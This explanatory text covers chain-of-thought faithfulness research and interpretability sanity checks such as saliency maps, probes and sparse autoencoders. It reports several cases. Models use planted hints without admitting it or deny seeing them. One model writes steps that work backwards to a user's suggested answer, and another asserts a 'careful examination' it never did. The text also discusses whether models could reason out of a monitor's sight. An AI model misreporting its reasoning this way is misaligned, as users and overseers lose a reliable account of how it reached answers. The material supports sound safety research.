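Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process that uses logical steps to reach a new goal. A checked proof of an open problem shows that the goal was new and that the written steps are logical, but the definition also concerns how the network found those steps, which the proof doesn't show. A system might work out a plan and follow it, or it might try many steps that resemble those in earlier proofs and keep the few that the checker accepts. Lean would accept the same proof from either process.

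## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A user who suspects that a model took a shortcut wants to know how it found its answer, not just whether the answer is correct. Many language models write out steps before they answer. This *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, reads like a record of someone thinking, so it seems the natural place to look.

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written becomes input for the next token. Its reasoning steps can therefore affect the answer, just as the question does. But they may have no effect if the network's activations already determine the answer before the model writes the first step.

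Researchers test separately whether the written reasoning affects the answer and whether it mentions what influenced the answer, because it can do one without the other. Suppose a user remarks that the answer is probably 40, and the model writes steps that lead to 40 without mentioning the remark. Changing a step might well change the answer, so the reasoning affects it, but a reader wouldn't learn that the remark influenced the model. A model could also settle on 40 before writing anything and then truthfully write that it followed the user, in which case deleting that sentence wouldn't change the answer.

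### Cutting and altering the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering the reasoning. They had a model with 175 billion weights write 100 step-by-step solutions to each of many multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they cut each solution off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, each time asking the model to answer without further reasoning. In another, they replaced one sentence with an incorrect version, let the model continue from there, and asked for the answer again.

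The model evidently used what it had written when it answered a question about television ownership. In the question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of the whole population with at least four. It multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its solution to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

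The table gives results for five of the eight tasks. The last two columns average over all the places where the researchers cut the text or put in a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
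| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's written reasoning greatly improved its accuracy on algebra and strongly affected its answers, but did little of either on easy science questions. On logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

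Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model the same extra computing time but no content. Accuracy did not rise. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the specific wording did not carry hidden information.

These tests can miss a step that matters. If a number appears in two sentences, or in the question as well, deleting one copy leaves the model with the other.

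### Planting a hint

The experimenter has to know what affected the answer to test whether the written reasoning mentions it. Pfungst's solution of supplying the cue deliberately works here too. In an invented example, a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions, and the experimenter then asks them all again, adding each time that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong option.

- The model had already chosen the professor's option on 20 questions, so these can't show an effect.
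- On 50 of the other 180, it switches to the professor's option.
- In 15 of those 50 cases, its written reasoning gives the professor's opinion as a reason.

The score is the share of switched answers whose text admits the hint:

admission rate = 15 / 50 = 30%

The rate excludes the 130 questions on which the model did not switch to the professor's option, even if the text discusses the professor at length. Some of the 50 switches may be accidents, because any change to a prompt's wording can change a model's answer. If 5 were accidents and none of those texts mentioned the professor, the rate for the other 45 would be 15 / 45, or 33%. Repeating the questions with an irrelevant remark instead of the hint would show roughly how many accidents to expect.

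Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put cues into the prompt, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models' written reasoning did not mention the cues, even though the cues shifted their answers.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether two reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned using it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When Chen's team trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, the models used them more, but their reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

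Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning included an acknowledgment of the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen's team had found. Young's hints were blunter, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two studies used different criteria for acknowledgments.

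In Young's data, the rate of admission depends heavily on how it is judged. The main judge, a language model, had to decide whether the written argument *depended* on the hint. A second method mostly looked for telltale phrases, so mentioning the hint was usually enough. For the professor hint, the judge found admissions in 53.9% of cases and the second method in 97.3%. Nearly every text mentioned the professor, but many then seemed to argue for the answer on other grounds. A reader could therefore almost always have learned from the text that a hint was present, but would often have been misled about what decided the answer.

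Users may not see when a model's reasoning mentions a hint, because many products show only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a summary and leaves out most of the reasoning.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models used a hint in the question but wrote that they saw none. Denying the hint is harder to excuse than omitting it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any readable account of a computation has to leave most of it out, so an omission doesn't necessarily make the account false. But the experiment only counts cases where the answer changed after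 the hint appeared, and if the hint caused that change, it is the most important thing for the explanation to include.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

Users seldom plant hints in their questions, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for misleading reasoning in answers to plain questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?", where exactly one answer must be yes. Fifteen models answered each question ten times, writing out their reasoning.

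When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no in 198 of 200 tries. It argued correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it answered no in 126 of 200 tries, although the correct answer is yes. One of these answers argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any practical sense. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the second rejects the kind of comparison the model made in the first.

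Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other. The errors also had to match the model's general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this measure, 13.49% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were unfaithful, as were 0.37% of DeepSeek-R1's and 0.04% (two pairs) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's when it reasoned at length.

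Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore does badly in the hint experiment and almost perfectly in this one. The two results are compatible because the percentages have different denominators. Chen's team divided by only the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin's team divided by all pairs, including the many that the model got right.

A model might also contradict itself because a different wording leads it to recall different facts. Its written reasoning could then accurately show how it reached its answer, even if the facts were wrong. This may explain many of the cases, since in the typical model about half of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts but the same style of argument. Recall can't explain another 18%, in which only the argument changed. Earlier versions of the results, which ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, were also inflated by ambiguous questions that the researchers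 later removed.

Arcuschin and colleagues found another kind of misleading text in solutions to university competition problems. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, gave the right answer, n = 1. But it tried only one set of numbers for n = 2, then wrote that a "careful examination" had ruled out every larger n. When the researchers showed that step to the same model in a separate conversation, it judged the step obviously invalid. They conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

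### Deciding too early

Cutting the reasoning short can also reveal a shortcut that the text doesn't mention. A model that works a problem out should grow more confident as the steps accumulate, whereas one that has taken the answer from a cue should be confident almost from the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, built a detector on this idea. After each step they force the model to begin its final answer, and they record how it spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. They measure the spread by its *entropy*:

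entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, so the choice is nearly certain. The detector adds up this confidence over the whole text, and a high total means an early decision.

The researchers tested the detector on three kinds of shortcut. In the mathematics version, some prompts gave the correct answer and attributed it to a Stanford professor. Some models trained on questions whose index number equaled the answer. Others trained with a faulty grading program that also accepted any number divisible by 5. A solution counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or the faulty grader but failed without it.

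On mathematics, the detector ranked a random shortcut above a random genuine solution 78% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of shortcut. On programming questions, it did so 64% to 77% of the time. GPT-4o, which looked for problems in the written reasoning, did worse than the detector on mathematics, with F1 scores of 0.59 to 0.66 compared with 0.73 to 0.95.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might read the texts better. The models under test were small, with 3 or 4 billion weights. Early confidence is suspicious only on a hard question. On an easy one, such as naming the capital of France, a model can be confident of the right answer before it writes anything. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging problems for the mathematics test, to provoke shortcuts, so its scores don't measure how well the detector works on easy ones.

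### What readers think led to what

Most people who consult a model's written reasoning read it without running experiments and form an impression of which step led to which. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured how often that impression is right.

The researchers first had to establish which steps actually influenced which, treating each sentence as a step. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote solutions to 15 easy school mathematics problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. They repeated this for every earlier sentence except the one immediately before. The models always chose their most probable next token, so chance could not change the result.

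Another language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the old one, from 0 to 10. The researchers took a rating of 2 or less to mean that the deleted sentence had influenced the old one, and a rating of 8 or more to mean that it had not. They discarded the ratings in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

From these data they made 50 multiple-choice questions. Readers saw the problem, the reasoning up to a marked sentence, and four earlier sentences as options. Only one of the four changed the marked sentence when deleted. As a clue, readers also saw how the replacement sentence began.

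In one question, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and the marked sentence in the model's reasoning is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although another option looks like the obvious source because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Without the "step by step" sentence, the model began its next one with "So first, maybe I should find" instead.

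Eighty people with university degrees answered all 50 questions, with bonus payments for good scores. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best reader scored 48%. A scientific education, frequent use of AI and more time per question made no detectable difference. Even when at least 50% of readers chose the same option, which happened on half of the questions, that option was right only 40% of the time.

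The James example also shows a limit of the experiment, which measured what influences the next sentence rather than what influences the answer. The 60 metres appear in the problem itself, so deleting the sentence that repeats them removes no information. Deleting "let me break this down" changes what kind of sentence comes next, but the model might well have reached the same total by another route. Readers who picked the sentence with the number may have been right about which fact the model needed but wrong about which words prompted it to write that fact down.

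The error still matters to anyone who uses the text to work out how a model reached its answer, because a sentence that readers would skip as filler can redirect the reasoning. Some texts may also be easier to follow than others. Readers got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, but there were only 50 questions in all, so a few unusual ones could explain part of the gap.

### A sum that the model explained wrongly

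Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's description of its method with a trace of its internal computation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

To produce the trace, the researchers used a method described in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them, then followed the computation through the substitute. The trace instead showed two paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the result by adding rough values, one near 36 and one near 60, to get a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number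 ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5. Nothing in the trace corresponded to carrying a 1.

An experiment on a different text supports the part about the last digit. The same "6 plus 9" component was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, which should be 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

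According to Anthropic, the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. But to add in a single step, it had to develop its own method, which textbooks don't describe. Readers can mistake the explanation for the model's actual method because they tend to see human-like reasoning in fluent text, and the model explains addition as a person would.

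The trace is also an explanation that could be wrong. Anthropic notes that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. In this case, the model also wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first and taken the answer from those steps, carrying would have been part of how it reached the answer.

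In a second case from the same research, the model wrote its steps before its answer. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said in the prompt that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and 5 times 0.8 is 4. According to the trace, it had found the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. When the researchers changed the user's number, the written steps changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever the user suggested.

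### When the model needs the text

Written reasoning can be informative even when it leaves out a cause of the model's answer. Bowen Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a text that does not mirror the internal computation may still reveal misbehaviour often enough to be worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* similarly argues that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call such monitoring imperfect but promising, and warn that it may be fragile.

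The argument that written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer is strongest for tasks the model can't do without writing. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a calculation with many steps that each depend on the previous one may not fit into that amount. The model then has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text must contain them in some form. Scott Emmons and colleagues state this claim in the title of a 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The results of Lanham and colleagues fit this claim, because interfering with the text changed most answers on algebra, where writing helped most.

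The hint experiments mostly test situations in which a model has little need for written reasoning, since it can adopt the option a professor suggests on a multiple-choice question without working anything out. Even if models rarely admit to using such hints, that doesn't show that the steps they write out in a long calculation are fictitious.

In the cosine case, however, the user's number made the calculation unnecessary, even though the model could not have done it without writing. For the argument to hold, the task must be hard and the prompt must contain nothing that would let the model skip the work. A reader may not know whether the prompt contains such a shortcut.

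Newer models also need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. The researchers expect written reasoning to reveal less about models as they improve. Lanham and colleagues had already found in 2023 that larger models' answers depended less on their written steps in most of the tasks studied. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) reports that safety researchers had raised this concern about a newly released OpenAI model.

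Training might reverse some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their own final output. This helped in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, for example because training had compressed it. But a text can predict an answer well without naming its cause, just as "The cosine is 0.8" perfectly predicts the final 4.

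Researchers therefore have to test whether written reasoning can be trusted for each model and each kind of task. A simple first check is to have the model answer without written reasoning and see whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the model can produce its answers without the steps, and the steps may not have contributed to them.

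## Why can explanation tools find structure in an untrained network?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, so researchers also look inside the network. Their tools produce pictures, accuracy scores and labels that can be convincing even when there is nothing to find. Researchers can check a tool by running it on a *null model*, a comparison network in which the mechanism in question cannot exist. The null model usually has the same design as the network under study but random weights. If the tool explains both networks equally well, its explanation is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

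### Heatmaps that ignore the weights

A heatmap method gives each pixel of the image a number. The simplest method, the *gradient*, measures how much the score for a label would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Guided backpropagation* calculates the gradient backwards through the layers but sets negative values to zero on the way.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image classifiers one layer after another, starting at the output, and recomputed the heatmaps each time. For an image of a junco, a small bird, the gradient heatmap changed as the network lost what it had learned, but the guided backpropagation heatmap stayed almost the same, even when every weight was random.

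A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

The heatmaps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a neural network. A heatmap that outlines a bird in a photo is convincing because people would look at the bird themselves.

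Some methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient at each point by the point's value. With random weights, the bird remained visible, but the pattern of positive and negative influence no longer matched the original. The shape can remain visible because the input values are part of the calculation. For example, if a network's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the method gives the two inputs attributions of w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. When x₂ is zero, its attribution is zero whatever the weights are. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background points are zero, so the heatmap always has the shape of the digit.

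These results count against only some heatmap methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changed the heatmaps from every tested method that left the gradient unmodified.

The choice of images also matters, because if a picture contains only one object, heatmaps for a trained and a random network may both mark it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with several objects, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. Their heatmaps marked the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. The paper still accepts that a method can't explain a network if its output doesn't depend on that network. A fair test needs images in which the suspected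 cue and the intended feature are in different places, like the copyright tag and the horse.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations for a word or sentence. A probe may reach high accuracy by learning the property itself, though researchers often take high accuracy as a sign that the network had already learned it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe can simply learn to match the activations for "walk" with the label "verb".

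Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising words. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept throughout, so "dog" might always have tag 17. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

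| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence of how much grammar ELMo represents. Cutting the probe's hidden layer to 10 units lowered part-of-speech accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and made memorising much harder.

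Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained network. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and low selectivity isn't always due to the probe.

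### One neuron, several meanings

To interpret a single unit, or *neuron*, researchers run a large dataset of sentences through the network, pick out the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for a common theme. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that a neuron in BERT could seem to stand for one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts this among "interpretability illusions", explanations that look valid but don't reflect the network's computation.

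The likely reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a neuron responds to the names of rivers and to baking terms. In a collection of travel writing, the sentences that activate it most would all be about rivers, and in a collection of recipes they would all be about baking. A researcher who labeled the neuron from either collection would describe those sentences correctly but the neuron incorrectly. A second collection from a different source can expose the mistake if it contains the other theme.

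### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers developed *sparse autoencoders* to separate such mixed meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activations of one layer and rewrites them as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, called the feature's direction, and each z gives the strength of that feature for the current input. Training pushes the sum to match the activations while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. People or a language model then label each feature from the texts in which it is strongest.

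In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on three versions of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights: the trained models, the same models before training, and versions with newly drawn random weights. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, it then received texts with certain words marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. A feature counts as interpretable if these judgments are accurate.

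The trained and random networks got similar scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores differ between trained and random networks with only one layer.

Training did change the range of tokens that features responded to. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one particular token or a handful of them, in late layers as much as in early ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. The average score didn't reflect this difference because a feature that responds to a single token is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't show that sparse autoencoders succeed on trained networks, not that they fail.

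In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, they froze every feature's direction at random values. In another, they froze the weights that determine which inputs trigger a feature. In a third, training could move the directions only a limited distance from their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of making targeted changes to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

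The third version is a lenient null model, though, because it allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a second experiment that is harder to dismiss. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, some common and most rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best design recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so a good reconstruction didn't mean that an autoencoder had found the right features.

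### Who supplies the meaning of a description?

Features from random networks also show how much of a plain-language description can come from the model that writes it. In the procedure that Heap and colleagues used, this model receives the texts and the words on which a feature was active, but no information about how the network computed anything. Any meaning beyond the words themselves therefore has to come from the model writing the description.

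Heap and colleagues published sample features from networks in which every weight was random, including the *embeddings* (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network). They showed each feature with its three strongest examples.

| Active token | Where it appeared | From the description |
|---|---|---|
| trainers | tennis coaching, medical simulators, sports shoes | "people who train others", also units of measurement and abbreviations |
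| Stark | the town of Starkville, a lighting company, Tony Stark | people or entities with authority over something |
| Christian | Hans Christian Andersen (twice), Christian leaders | proper nouns and other nouns, often linked to religion or technology |

An untrained network has not learned that trainers teach people, and this feature was just as active when the word meant shoes. "Responds to the token 'trainers'" would be a much weaker claim that still fits all three examples. The describing model had probably seen more examples than the three published ones, which may explain the odd additions about measurement and abbreviations, but nothing in a random network could make a feature represent authority.

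A good score doesn't rule out this kind of error. Suppose a feature responds only to "trainers" and its description is "people who train others". A model that uses the description to check marked words will often accept "trainers" and reject "window" or "because", so the description will score well. To find out whether the feature has the broader meaning, a researcher would have to include texts with "coach" and "instructor", and texts in which "trainers" means shoes. The sentence pairs that separated word overlap from meaning used the same design.

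### The dead salmon and the test named after it

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis showed apparent responses in parts of its brain. Such an analysis tests each of the thousands of small volumes in a scan separately. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms. The simplest correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so the threshold for each test here would be 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005.

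*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately reproduces the mistake with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers searched its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and found components that correlated with whether the review was positive. They expected a correction for the number of tests to remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the same network also did better than guessing, and the correction would not remove that result, because the random activations do contain information the probe can use.

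The paper therefore compares the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher first computes a score for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, then draws new random weights B times and repeats the whole analysis on each random network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1 / (B + 1). If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

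The paper's own experiments use 100 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | better at every layer | no significant difference at any layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | better | significantly better only in the middle layers |
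| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | better, even before the first layer | significantly better in the final layers |

The sentiment experiment shows that scoring above chance on this task is not evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment. BERT may still represent sentiment, because the probe saw only an average over all the words in a sentence, which discards their order, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, although it never became significant. Similarly, the layers that failed the test on parts of speech still contain information about them, but much of that information is available from the tokens alone, before the network processes them.

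For geography, the researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, meaning that it explained roughly 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 0.38. Probes on the last layer did better when the layers were trained than when they were random, so the trained layers contribute some geographical information. But someone who compared the last layer's result only with chance would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

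The multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study can return if a researcher tests every layer separately. With twelve layers, the simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 12, or about 0.0042. Comparing the trained network with 100 random networks can't produce a p-value that small, however well the trained network does, because reaching the threshold takes at least 239 random networks.

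### Why random weights preserve so much

A random network responds consistently to its input even though it hasn't learned anything. The same word always enters as the same list of numbers, and different words almost always enter as different lists, which is often enough for a probe to find structure.

Suppose an untrained network represents three words with two random numbers each.

| Word | First number | Second number | First minus second |
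|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| bad | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| film | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn to subtract the second number from the first and classify positive results as favourable. Given the average over each sentence, it computes 0.6 for "good film" and −0.5 for "bad film", so it classifies both correctly. The network's random numbers identify the words but carry no information about sentiment, and the probe learned from its labels which words appear in favourable reviews. With the hundreds of numbers per token in a real network, the same method works for a much larger vocabulary.

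Random layers can pass this information on. Each layer begins by multiplying its input by a table of weights, W. If the input is a sum of a few features, the output is a sum of the same features with new directions:

W × (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁ × (Wd₁) + z₂ × (Wd₂)

The strengths z₁ and z₂ haven't changed, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the output may find the same features. The layer's other operations complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that the structure survives them too.

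One of their control experiments supports this explanation. They took a *trained* network and replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time it occurred, so a token like "trainers" no longer had a consistent embedding. The interpretability scores fell to about chance, below those of an untrained network with consistent embeddings.

Random layers may also create some structure. When Heap and colleagues fed pure noise into a small random network, an autoencoder could describe the output with few features almost as easily as when the input had been built from features. They leave open which effect matters more in language models. In image networks, the network's design also contributes structure. Adebayo and colleagues showed that heatmaps for a simple one-layer convolutional network mostly highlight edges.

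### What a comparison with random networks leaves open

An explanation that fits a random network as well as a trained one may still be true. Heap and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder might be describing a random network correctly, since the network does carry information about which tokens it receives. The explanation "this feature responds to the token 'trainers'" can be true both before and after training. Comparing the trained network with a random one only rules out the claim that the feature is evidence of something learned.

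A method must pass the comparison to support that claim, but passing proves little else. For example, a heatmap method that printed the network's weights in scrambled order would pass the weight-randomisation test without explaining anything, because its output would change completely whenever the weights did.

A probe can also score higher on a trained network than on every random network by detecting a property that the trained network never uses. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes detect such properties. To find out whether a network relies on the property a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

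The answer also depends on which null model the researcher chooses. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the embeddings, as in the geography experiment, tests whether the later layers added anything. A partly trained network is a more demanding comparison, because it has already learned the simple patterns in its data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting false discoveries with such comparisons "a low bar". A probe for sarcasm, for example, could do better on a trained network than on a hundred random ones just because the trained network groups rude words together.

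## How do interventions inside a network test an explanation?

An *intervention* changes an activation inside the network while it is running. Pfungst did something similar from outside the horse when he withheld, blocked and supplied the cue. An intervention tests an explanation only if the explanation predicts the output after the change.

### Removing a component

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution. The next layer still needs a number from that component, so the researcher has to choose a replacement:

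- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over many inputs.
- *Resampling* sets it to the value it had on another input, chosen at random.

The choice of replacement value can decide the result of an ablation. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every input and the next layer subtracts 10. The component carries no information about the input, yet zero ablation shifts the next layer's result by 10 and may ruin the network's answers. Mean ablation changes nothing, which is the right result if the question is whether the component carries information. But suppose another component outputs +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones. Its average is about 0, a value that later layers may never have received, so they may respond abnormally.

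Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* recommends resampling, which replaces a component's activation with its value on a random other input. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activation carries no relevant information about the current input. Resampling tests this claim because it breaks only the activation's link to the current input and keeps everything that is typical of the component.

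### Activation patching

*Activation patching* also takes the replacement from another input, but the researcher picks that input for a purpose. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence (the *clean* input) and store the activation of one component.
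2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" (the *corrupted* input), but insert the stored activation.
3. See whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

To put a number on the result, researchers often take the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" and compute

patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 4 on the clean input, −4 on the corrupted input and 2 after patching, the patching score is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Patching the component restored three quarters of the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a negative score means it moved the answer further towards "Rome".

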